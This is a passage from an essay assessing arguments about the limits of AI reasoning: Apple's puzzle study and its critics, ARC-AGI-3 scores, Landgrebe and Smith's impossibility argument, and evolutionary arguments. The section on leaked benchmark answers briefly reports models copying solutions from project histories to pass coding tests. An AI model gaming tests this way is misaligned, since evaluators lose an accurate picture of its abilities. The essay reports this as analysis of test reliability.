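The main tests compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 with non-reasoning versions, which answer without long reasoning. The researchers also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. They analysed 25 attempts at each puzzle size and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A single illegal move made an attempt a failure. On the smallest puzzles, the non-reasoning models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and both kinds failed on the largest.

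The models' reasoning also got longer as the puzzles got larger, but it began to shrink shortly before the models started to fail, even though they mostly had plenty of tokens left. The decrease was clearest in o3-mini and weakest in Claude.

Telling the models how to solve the puzzle didn't help either. This is striking for Tower of Hanoi, because the instructions leave nothing to work out. It is less so for Checker Jumping, where the instructions describe a trial-and-error search that may take far more steps than the solution itself.

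### What the study concluded

Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models fail to develop general reasoning abilities "beyond certain complexity thresholds" and that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers". They acknowledged that their puzzles cover only a narrow slice of reasoning.

Other people went further. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple's LLM study draws an important distinction about reasoning models*, anyone following the reactions would think the paper had toppled the whole industry. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) reports that critics of AI took Apple's paper as conclusive evidence that the models lack genuine reasoning. The study doesn't support this, since the models it tested solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks almost every time, and long reasoning helped them on medium-sized puzzles.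 But its title did invite the stronger reading by calling thinking an illusion.

The argument from "these models fail at eight disks" to "language models can't solve long problems" needs two more premises. The first is that the models failed because they lacked an ability, not because of how the researchers tested them. The second is that later models of the same kind will lack it too. Anyone who expects language models to improve will reject the second premise, so the argument begs the question unless separate evidence supports that premise.

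### Impossible puzzles and long answers

The first widely read reply was Lawsen's *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Lawsen meant it partly as a joke and let Claude Opus do most of the writing, but one of its objections is clearly right. Apple's researchers included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which have no solution, and counted every answer to them as a failure.

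They removed these puzzles from the revised paper. They say the puzzle's "dynamics shift considerably" at six pairs, which is an odd description because the puzzle has no solution at that size. But they are right that this doesn't affect their main result for River Crossing, since most of their models were already failing with three pairs.

Lawsen's other main objection is that the models ran out of tokens. The answer for 13 disks takes some 82,000 tokens at about 10 per move, more than the limit of 64,000. The revised paper also drops all puzzles with more than 12 disks. But the answer for eight disks takes only about 2,600 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the models failed well before they reached the limit. He suggests that they chose to stop early, and quotes a model that broke off a solution "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early can't explain most of the failures, because the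 first illegal move in the eight-disk puzzle typically came around move 40 or 50 out of 255.

Errors also accumulate, as in LeCun's argument. If a model had a constant 1% chance of a mistake on each move, its success rate would fall from 73% with five disks to 8% with eight, so a sudden drop doesn't require a sudden change in the model. But a constant error rate wouldn't explain why Claude made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with 10.

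### What independent tests found

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, at the Spanish National Research Council, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They kept each Tower of Hanoi answer short by asking for only a few moves at a time, starting from the position the model had last reached. The model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies working together had trouble with only four. They mostly made legal moves but went back and forth without reaching the goal. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) also found that models giving the whole solution at once failed at about seven or eight disks.

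The results were different for River Crossing. When given only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the smallest ones, including the three-pair puzzle that most of the models Apple tested had failed. It even solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat that held four. It still had difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat that held three, and it used the most tokens on those puzzles.

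So even after other researchers had repaired the tests, models still failed at least two puzzles: Tower of Hanoi from about eight disks, and the tightest solvable versions of River Crossing. But a system built from models can solve Tower of Hanoi at sizes where a single model fails. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. It divides the task into single moves and has several model outputs vote on each one.

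### Competence and performance

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success, and competence as its capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other. A student might know the subject but fail an exam because of anxiety, or pass by cheating without knowing it. Millière and Rathkopf think researchers are quick to suspect that a language model has succeeded without competence, but rarely ask whether something is keeping a competent model from succeeding.

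They describe two biases that result from judging models by human standards. The first, which they call auxiliary oversight, is treating every failure as proof that an ability is missing and overlooking other causes. For example, researchers found that people did better than language models on sentences with deeply nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better.

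The second bias, mechanistic chauvinism, is denying that a model has an ability because it works differently from a person. A network may have learned a method of addition that no human uses. If the method works for any numbers, Millière and Rathkopf see no reason to say the network can't add.

A defender of language models can abuse the words "under ideal conditions" by blaming every failure on the conditions. To avoid this, the defender has to name the obstacle and show that the model succeeds without it. Lawsen named answer length as the obstacle. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed it, the model still failed at about eight disks, so answer length had not caused the failure.

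The opposite error is to take success by a shortcut for the ability itself. Millière and Rathkopf's example is a system that looks up memorised sums in a giant table. It gets those sums right but can't add new numbers. Some of the successes in the puzzle dispute are also less impressive than they look. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. But programs for this puzzle are in countless textbooks, so the models may simply have remembered one. (Lawsen also says that he ran too few trials for firm statistics.)

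The river crossing with 100 pairs is easier than it sounds. The boat holds four people, so one pair can ferry the others across one pair at a time, and no actor is ever separated from their agent. This takes 99 trips over and 98 back, or 197 in total, and every round trip follows the same pattern. This method doesn't work with a boat for three. The model had to plan to solve the puzzles with four or five pairs, and it found those hard.

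### Letting the models write programs

Apple's researchers did not let the models run programs. They compared this to a mathematics exam, in which the teacher already knows the answers and wants to see whether the student understands the method. This restriction is reasonable for testing how well a model can carry out a long series of steps by itself. The researchers also asked how a model that can't do this reliably could be expected to write complex code.

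Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026) give an answer in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, using a task that blocks shortcuts. The model receives the first terms of a long, randomly generated formula, along with 32 new examples of the formula's output, and has to find the next term. It must calculate what the earlier terms contribute to each example and cancel that out, so every earlier term adds work. A random guess has a 1 in 220 chance of being right.

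| Earlier terms | GPT-5.6 Sol alone | GPT-5.6 Sol with code | Claude Opus 4.8 alone | Claude Opus 4.8 with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| 127 | 3% | 100% | 3% | 98% |
| 255 | 1% | 88% | 0% | 98% |

Four of the six misses behind the 88% were server errors. So models that could hardly ever do the calculation themselves could write a program that did it. In a test with two small Qwen models, Koplow and colleagues left a working program in view but no longer let the models run it, and both models' performance fell to about the level of guessing.

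These results support Apple's researchers on one point, since frontier models from 2026 still collapsed on a long calculation when they had to do it alone, even though they could write out their reasoning. But this failure did not justify doubts about writing code, at least for programs of this kind. Someone who says that the system with code "isn't really reasoning" may be right about the language model inside it. If the target is doing work, though, refusing to count the program comes close to mechanistic chauvinism.

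### From under 1% to 70% in eight months

The ARC-AGI-3 test shows how quickly a failure can become outdated. It consists of simple computer games without instructions, so players have to work out the controls and the goal by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions a player needs compared with people. ARC Prize, which runs the test, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition includes how efficiently a system learns, unlike one based on the work it can do.

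When ARC Prize launched the test in March 2026, its paper *ARC-AGI-3* reported that frontier models scored under 1%. The November scores are from ARC Prize, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier models at launch | March | under 1% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
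| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The setups differ in the harness, the software around the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the code that controls how a program calls the model, including what information the model gets each time. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in July the standard setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest part of the game record when it grew too long. The model had to work out the game again at every turn from its past moves and a few short notes. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

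So forgetting accounted for a large part of the failure. Both settings are general features of OpenAI's service and contain no information about the games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts such settings as fair, but not harnesses built for the test. The adapted setup also makes the models' conditions more like those of people, who don't forget their plans after every move.

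The 99.9% score on the adapted setup is a poor basis for measuring progress, however, and The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI for relying on it. Comparing it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% would mix the effects of a better model and a better memory. The standard setup gives a cleaner comparison, and the rise there from under 1% to 70.3% is enough to show that the early failure was not a lasting limit. Outsiders also cannot read the reasoning that the adapted setup preserves, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives one clue to where the gain comes from. With reasoning effort set to "none", GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% on the standard setup and 96.7% on the adapted one. If that setting does switch the reasoning off, much of the gain must come from keeping a better record of the game.

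ARC Prize, which designed the test, had predicted that people would continue to need fewer actions than AI systems. That prediction failed within six months, when GPT-6 Astra, on the adapted setup, needed fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels.

None of these scores shows that a model has reached AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested people may later date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model. ARC Prize disagrees and points out that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world. A perfect score on them is as narrow a basis for judging general intelligence as a failure at eight disks.

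### Checking whether a failure will last

Before treating a failure as a limit of the approach, one should vary the test conditions, test people under the same conditions, and check whether newer models of the same kind still fail. On ARC-AGI-3, changing what the model could remember made a large difference, and newer models did far better even without that change. On Tower of Hanoi, asking for shorter answers barely changed the results, but dividing the work into single moves and taking a vote on each did change them.

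The Apple study didn't compare the models with people. A fair comparison would give people paper but no disks, because the models could write notes but had no puzzle in front of them. It would also fail anyone who made a single illegal move in 255. Researchers would still have to choose which people to test. ARC Prize says humans can solve all of its games, but OpenAI estimates from the official records that the average tester scored 48% on the public ones.

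Progress in newer models is also better measured in moves than in disks. A model that can make twice as many moves without a mistake gains only one disk on Tower of Hanoi. If the number of correct moves doubled every 3.6 months, like METR's time horizon, it would grow tenfold in a year, but the breaking point would rise by only about three disks, which could look almost like a fixed limit on a chart of disks. If several generations of models still failed at about 255 moves, whatever the setup, and people with paper managed many more, that would be good evidence of a limit.

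## Landgrebe and Smith's argument that minds are too complex to model

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, argued in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2022) that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. They kept the argument in a second edition (2025) and restated it in October 2026 in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026). They cite with approval the study in which Apple's researchers suspected a barrier because models failed their puzzles, but their own argument doesn't depend on how any model performs.

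In their book, Landgrebe and Smith count a machine as an AGI if its intelligence equals or exceeds that of people, or if it can cope with the problems of the human world about as well as people do.

### From complex systems to "no AGI"

The argument has four steps:

1. Human intelligence is something that a complex system does, namely a human body living in a natural and social environment.
2. Nobody can make an adequate mathematical model of such a system.
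3. Computers can only run mathematical models.
4. So no computer can have human intelligence, and AGI is impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" as a technical term. Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, lists the seven features of complex systems given in their book. For example, a complex system gains and loses parts, takes in energy from outside, and is chaotic, so tiny differences at the start can become large ones later. Organisms, markets and the weather are all complex in this sense. Landgrebe and Smith contrast them with "logic systems", such as simple engineered devices, whose behaviour engineers can predict from equations.

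In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2024) asks what kind of impossibility the "cannot" in the second step refers to. In their book, Landgrebe and Smith compare AGI to a perpetual motion machine and say that it is mathematically impossible, like solving the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine whether every program will eventually stop. As Rapaport points out, Landgrebe and Smith offer no such proof. They examine the known kinds of mathematical model and argue that none of them fits, which is evidence that nobody can model these systems now. To rule out new mathematics, they say that it would require a bigger revolution than the invention of calculus, and that leading physicists such as Feynman and Heisenberg thought such a revolution impossible. Bar-Hillel similarly generalized from existing translation programs to imaginable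 ones in 1960.

Simon grants the second step for the sake of argument, because mathematicians have proved that no algorithm can answer certain questions about complex systems. But he adds that nobody has shown that a machine would have to answer those questions.

### A gamble that grows on average and ruins most players

Landgrebe and Smith put most weight on one feature of complex systems, non-ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Dice are ergodic in this sense, because a thousand throws of one die and one throw each of a thousand dice both average about 3.5. For a quantity $X$ that changes over time, the condition is

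$$\lim_{T \to \infty} \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T X(t)\,dt = E[X]$$

with the long-run average of a single case on the left and the average over all cases on the right.

Their example of a process that breaks this rule is a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. In each round, a coin toss multiplies the player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. These average 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5% a round. But a player who starts with \$100, wins once and loses once has 100 × 1.5 × 0.6 = \$90, whichever came first. That is a loss of about 5% a round, because $\sqrt{1.5 \times 0.6} \approx 0.949$. After 100 rounds, average wealth is about \$13,150, but a player with 50 wins and 50 losses has 52 cents. Only about 14% of players are ahead, and a few very lucky ones account for nearly all of the average.

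The example is a good warning against trusting averages, but it doesn't show that non-ergodic processes resist modelling. A coin and two numbers model this one completely. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) shows that in gambles of this kind the growth rate of the logarithm of wealth is ergodic, even though wealth itself is not. Here that rate averages

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 1.5 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln 0.6 \approx -0.053$$

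per round, so anyone can predict that a player who keeps going will lose about 5% a round in the long run. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that their example is a simple one and say that it does not generalise to real complex systems. They may be right, but then something other than non-ergodicity has to explain why real systems can't be modelled.

### What changing data does to a learning machine

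The link to AI is that a machine learns from past data. Training makes the average error on $n$ examples small:

$$\hat{R}_n(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

Here $f$ is the trained model, $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is the right answer, and $\ell$ measures how far the model's output is from the right answer. Statistical theory gives conditions under which a small error on the examples guarantees a small error on new cases. The usual guarantee assumes that the new cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never meets this condition because non-ergodic processes keep changing the distribution.

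Landgrebe and Smith confuse non-ergodicity with the kind of change that makes what a system has learned unreliable. In the gamble, wealth never settles, but the coin and the multipliers stay the same, so a learner who works out the rule in the first ten rounds will still be right in the thousandth. Data can also change for reasons unrelated to ergodicity, such as when engineers train a network on daytime photographs and then use it at night.

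Changing data is still a real problem for machine learning, and the argument could rest on that alone. But that version would be invalid, because a model can work without any guarantee that it will. People who move to another country have no guarantee that their old habits will work there, and most of them manage. The assumption of a fixed distribution also describes a model that nobody updates, whereas developers retrain their models, and a model in use can look up events that happened after its training.

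### Does a machine need a model of the brain?

Even if the second step is true and nobody will ever have an adequate model of a whole human being, Landgrebe and Smith still have to show that this means no machine can have a human being's abilities.

The third step, like "predicting text is not thinking", has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that every program is a mathematical procedure, which is true. The strong reading is that a program can have an ability only if it models whatever had that ability before. The argument needs the strong reading to close the gap, but chess programs are a counterexample to it, since they beat every human player although nobody has an adequate model of a grandmaster's brain. The book states the strong reading as a separate premise, which Rapaport quotes: the "only way" to engineer human-level intelligence is to create a software emulation of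 the human neurocognitive system.

Rapaport, who has worked in AI for decades, says the field isn't trying to model the mind exactly. He distinguishes emulating a system, which means going through the same steps, from simulating it, which only means producing the same results. Human intelligence also varies, so a machine only has to fall within the human range, not match a particular person. On self-driving cars, he quotes the book's demand for "the sort of reliability that can be provided by mathematical proof". Human drivers don't offer that, and the cars only need to have fewer serious accidents than people do. Rapaport is skeptical of language models, which he thinks only appear to understand, but he objects that Landgrebe and Smith have ruled out one approach and overlooked others.

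Landgrebe and Smith deny that they require a perfect model. The definition of "adequate" that Simon quotes from their book supports them, because it allows a model to be wrong wherever the error doesn't matter for the purpose. So Rapaport overstates his case when he says that "adequate" means "perfect". But under this definition, it isn't enough to show that nobody can model the entire person. If the purpose is to cope with the world about as well as people do, Landgrebe and Smith have to show that no approximation is good enough for that.

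Landgrebe and Smith give one reason for thinking that nothing less than the whole system is enough. In illness or intoxication, a fault in one part of the brain can impair a person's thinking. This shows that human brains depend on their parts, but other intelligent systems may not need the same parts, just as electric cars run without the spark plugs that petrol cars need.

Simon also distinguishes predicting what one particular brain will do next from producing something that behaves like an intelligent being. The prediction may be hopeless, just as nobody can say days in advance which houses a hurricane will hit, but that is a different task from producing something that behaves like a hurricane. Simon compares this with the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine that people made music with even though it couldn't reproduce a human drummer's fine timing.

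The argument would also rule out things that already exist. Landgrebe and Smith count steam engines among the things whose physics nobody can model exactly, but Rapaport observes that people built them anyway. Natural selection produced brains without a model of a brain.

### Forecasting hurricanes

The weather is a standard example of a complex system, and computers now predict some of it very well. A Google DeepMind model trained on past weather records can forecast the paths of hurricanes days ahead, even though no two storms are the same.

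This doesn't refute Landgrebe and Smith, because they already accept that complex systems have useful partial models. They count language models among these, as partial models of how people put sentences together. But they deny that anyone can model the total behaviour of such a system. Weather forecasting supports them on that point, since no forecaster can say where a storm will be in two months.

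This concession weakens the argument, though. Deciding whether to evacuate a town doesn't require a model of the atmosphere's total behaviour. Once partial models are allowed, the dispute is about whether one of them, or many together, can do the work that people do. That is an empirical question, and the claim about total behaviour doesn't bear on it. People also rely on partial models. For example, someone deciding whether to take an umbrella has a much worse model of the weather than DeepMind does.

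### Two replies that prove less than they seem to

Optimists have answered Landgrebe and Smith with two theoretical arguments, and here Landgrebe and Smith are on firmer ground.

The first uses the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved around 1989. Take any continuous function $f$ on a closed and bounded set of inputs $K$, and any margin of error $\varepsilon$. Then there is a network with one hidden layer,

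$$g(x) = C\,\sigma(Ax + b)$$

that stays within the margin everywhere, so that $\|f(x) - g(x)\| < \varepsilon$ for every $x$ in $K$. The entries of $A$, $b$ and $C$ are the network's adjustable numbers, and $\sigma$ is a fixed curve that each hidden unit applies to its total. Almost any continuous curve will do, as long as it isn't a polynomial. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what one perceives to what one does, optimists say, some network computes it.

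Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem shows only that a suitable network exists, not that training on limited data will find it. They are right, and Xu and colleagues ran into the same gap when networks that could represent a planning strategy failed to learn it. The theorem also puts no limit on the number of hidden units, so the network could be too large to build, like Blockhead's table of every possible conversation.

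Their two further objections, that the theorem covers only a bounded set of inputs and only a fixed function, are weaker. Any real machine has sensors with a limited range and can take in only a limited amount of text at once. If the right response changes with circumstances, one can count the circumstances as part of the input, although this makes the function far harder to learn.

The second reply relies on a 1985 proposal by the physicist David Deutsch that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. A brain is a finite physical system, so a computer could simulate a brain and do whatever a brain can do.

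Landgrebe and Smith are right that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture. They also point out that a simulation needs an initial state. For a brain, that would be the state of roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles and of the surroundings with which they exchange energy and information. Nobody can measure this, and the principle provides neither the data nor a way to get them. Even if physics permits such a simulation, it doesn't follow that we will build one, because all the engineering remains to be done.

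But the physical argument does bear on the word "impossible". Landgrebe and Smith write that their claim is compatible with simulation in principle, since they assert that the necessary models are unobtainable in practice. Elsewhere in the same essay, they say that no machine will ever achieve AGI, and that this is a claim about what is possible. Whether the necessary models can be obtained in practice depends on what methods people have and on which models are needed.

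Landgrebe and Smith's last objection to the physical argument works against them. They say that even an exact simulation of a brain could not forecast an open environment. That is true, but the person whose brain it is can't forecast it either. The simulation would cope with the world as well as that person does, without an adequate model of it. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that people can respond suitably to situations nobody could have modelled, and they call this ability intelligence. So by their own account, intelligence doesn't require being able to forecast the environment.

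### Leaked answers and broken tests

Many people consider this argument irrelevant because AI systems keep scoring higher on tests of reasoning and expert knowledge. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the scores are unreliable because the questions and answers are often on the web, and so probably in the training data.

Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems from public software projects. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* explained why the company had stopped reporting scores on it. Every leading model OpenAI examined, including competitors' models, could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that looked almost impossible. One required a specific parameter name that the task never mentioned, and the model's written reasoning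 showed that it had memorized the name from the software's release notes.

The same audit also found a fault that lowers scores. OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that an earlier model often failed, and they found that 59.4% were defective, mostly because the tests rejected correct solutions or checked for things the task description didn't mention. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. A model that solved all the others without leaked information would score around 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. We can't tell from the audit whether bad tests lowered scores more than leaks raised them.

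Landgrebe and Smith then compare these scores with SWE-bench Pro, a newer test that its designers tried to protect from leaks, on which leading models scored roughly 23% at its release. They acknowledge that its tasks are also harder. But the 23% figure was out of date when they published it. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, from July 2026, reports that scores on the public part of the test rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

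The 80.3% pass rate doesn't give optimists much support either. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, so some of the passes must have been on broken tasks, and it no longer recommends the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* adds that some models had copied solutions from the projects' histories.

Landgrebe and Smith say that bad tests weaken the case for general intelligence in machines but don't show that it is impossible.

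### Proofs that nobody had written down

Landgrebe and Smith also predict that machines will fail tests with fresh material that developers can't train on, because machines can't handle "token sequences that are absent from their training material". Taken literally, the claim about token sequences is false, because few of the long answers machines write repeat a text word for word. A fairer reading is that machines can't solve problems whose solutions weren't in their training material.

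Unsolved problems in mathematics are a good test of that, because no known answer could have leaked. Many recent solutions also come with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, so the result doesn't depend on a grader who might prefer confident prose.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released full or partial solutions to 372 long-standing problems. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) says that 127 of them came with code for checking the proof. The company had posed about 4,000 problems that specialists had failed to solve, so the model's success rate was about 9%. OpenAI did not say which problems the model had failed to solve. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model mostly worked from a single prompt. OpenAI soon withdrew three of the papers, none of which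 had a Lean proof.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on the proof, which runs to 17 million lines of Lean, with the company's model Claude. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library ran the proof through several independent checkers and certified it within a day. International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) says that Alpöge steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made technical advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

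In December, Anthropic published a proof by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), from the website Go Check Yourself, describes an outside group's rebuild of the Lean version of the proof. The rebuilt proof passed three separate checkers. Its formal statement also matches the original problem, which matters because a computer can confirm a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

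Leaked answers can't explain these results, although leaked partial work might explain part of one. In September, OpenAI's model solved another famous problem, about the Navier-Stokes equations for fluids, and an academic then suggested that it may have drawn on his unpublished work. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI denies this. Models certainly use published methods, as mathematicians do.

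The proofs count against the argument as well as the prediction. Human brains find proofs, and Landgrebe and Smith hold that brains are complex systems that nobody can model. Yet machines now find proofs too, without anyone first having to model a mathematician's brain.

### Work without a proof checker

Landgrebe and Smith could reasonably reply that a system might be good at proving theorems and still be bad at running a school. Mathematics has fixed rules, and a computer can check whether a proof is correct. Their argument is mainly about situations without fixed rules or an automatic check, such as a long conversation in which people's intentions shift.

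There is less evidence on such work, and the results are less impressive. OpenAI estimates that its agents still failed at more than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, and even those tasks had a fairly clear goal. Landgrebe and Smith say that AI-written code often ignores the larger design around it, and they cite outages at Amazon in March 2026. In a footnote, they add that language models are very effective for programming if people review the output carefully.

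Their own essay suggests the right experiment, in which the tasks keep changing and developers can't prepare for them. One could give AI agents and people the same job for several months while the customers, rules and tools all change. If people adapted while the agents got steadily worse, and this held for several generations of agents, the result would strongly support a practical version of the argument. If the agents held up about as well as the people, it would be hard to see why the missing model was needed. Landgrebe and Smith say they are confident that machines will fail such tests, but they don't say what result would change their minds.

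### Does the target require it?

When someone argues that AI can never have something, it helps to ask whether the target requires it. The quickest way to find out is to check whether people have it. If they don't, a machine doesn't need it to do what people do. For example, people hold down jobs without an adequate model of the economy, their friends or their own brains.

If people do have the thing, the next step is to look for other ways of getting the same result. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who said in 1977, "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Sometimes there is no other way. A machine that does accounts has to get sums right somehow, and an argument that it never could would be serious. Likewise, any machine that does the full range of human work would have to cope with change, so Landgrebe and Smith's case would be stronger if they argued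 directly that machines can't do this and left out the model of the whole person.

Optimists tend to make the opposite mistake of treating a necessary condition for general intelligence as a sufficient one. For example, the universal approximation theorem removes one possible obstacle, because a network can't learn a solution it can't represent. But the theorem doesn't establish whether training would find that solution, or how much data and computing power it would take.

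## Arguments that an approach must succeed: evolution and scaling

Optimists have made claims as sweeping as Landgrebe and Smith's, starting with the document that gave the field its name. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed a summer workshop on "artificial intelligence" at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that every feature of intelligence "can in principle be so precisely described" that a machine could simulate it. They thought ten people could make a significant advance in two months on at least one of several problems, such as getting machines to use language. In 1965 Herbert Simon, who had helped write one of the first theorem-proving programs, went much further and forecast that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

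Stuart Armstrong, in *AI prediction case study 1*, reconstructs why this optimism seemed reasonable. The organisers had a long record of turning hard problems into simple models that worked. Computers were already doing mathematics that only skilled people had done before, and there was no obvious reason why parsing an English sentence should be harder. This was evidence, but only about problems that somebody had already described, so it didn't support the word "every". The IBM 701, which Rochester had designed, had about 9 kilobytes of memory, so anyone who expected intelligence from such machines also had to assume that most of the brain's processing was unnecessary.

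Simon's deadline passed in 1985. Machines now use language and solve problems once reserved for people, but nobody first wrote a precise description of how people do these things. Instead, engineers trained networks on text. One could call a network's billions of numbers a precise description, but the Dartmouth plan required writing the description in advance, which nobody could have done. The organisers' premise was therefore doubtful, but their goals didn't depend on it.

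### What evolution shows

A more popular argument is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to produce it too. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) examine versions of this argument by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers. Moravec compares artificial intelligence to flight, which birds and insects showed to be possible long before people managed it.

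This is good evidence that some physical process can produce human intelligence. Like the universal approximation theorem, it establishes that a solution exists without showing how to find it. It also doesn't favour any particular approach, and evolution certainly didn't work by predicting text. To get from there to a forecast, Shulman and Bostrom need four steps:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
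2. If it did, producing human intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution.
3. If it was not extremely hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably do it before long.

They warn that the third step can beg the question. It requires evidence from somewhere other than evolution that engineers are good enough at finding clever solutions, and someone who is confident enough in engineers doesn't need the evolutionary argument.

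Computing power might replace cleverness if engineers could rerun evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that about $10^{25}$ neurons exist in the world's animals at any one time. Simulating that many neurons through a billion years of evolution in one year would take between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ operations per second. The fastest supercomputer when they wrote could perform $10^{16}$. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation by selecting only for intelligence, but Shulman and Bostrom say the reduction might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude and that they have no basis for choosing among these figures.

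Even the low estimate comes to about $3 \times 10^{38}$ operations over the year. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than $10^{26}$, less than a trillionth as many. These models didn't gain their abilities by repeating evolution, so this version of the argument neither supports their method nor counts against it.

### Why observers always find that intelligence evolved

Shulman and Bostrom examine the second step most closely. Suppose that intelligence evolves on only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life. If the universe is large enough, it will still evolve somewhere, and the beings who live there will find that evolution produced them. Beings in a universe where intelligence evolves easily will find the same. We would therefore observe that intelligence had evolved on our planet however unlikely this was, so we can't infer from this observation alone how hard it was. This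 is an observation selection effect. It also answers Guerzhoy's suggestion that, if producing language users were intractable, something exponentially unlikely must have happened on Earth. Perhaps it did, and we could only have found ourselves on a planet where it had.

How much we can infer depends on how we should reason about our own existence, and philosophers disagree about that. Shulman and Bostrom compare two rules with a thought experiment. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms.

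Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should reason as if you were picked at random from all the people who exist. Being in the first ten rooms was certain if the coin landed heads and had a 1% chance if it landed tails, so the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), your existence is also evidence for hypotheses with more people. Before you look at your room number, tails is therefore 100 times as likely as heads. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms cancels this out, so the probability of heads is 50%.

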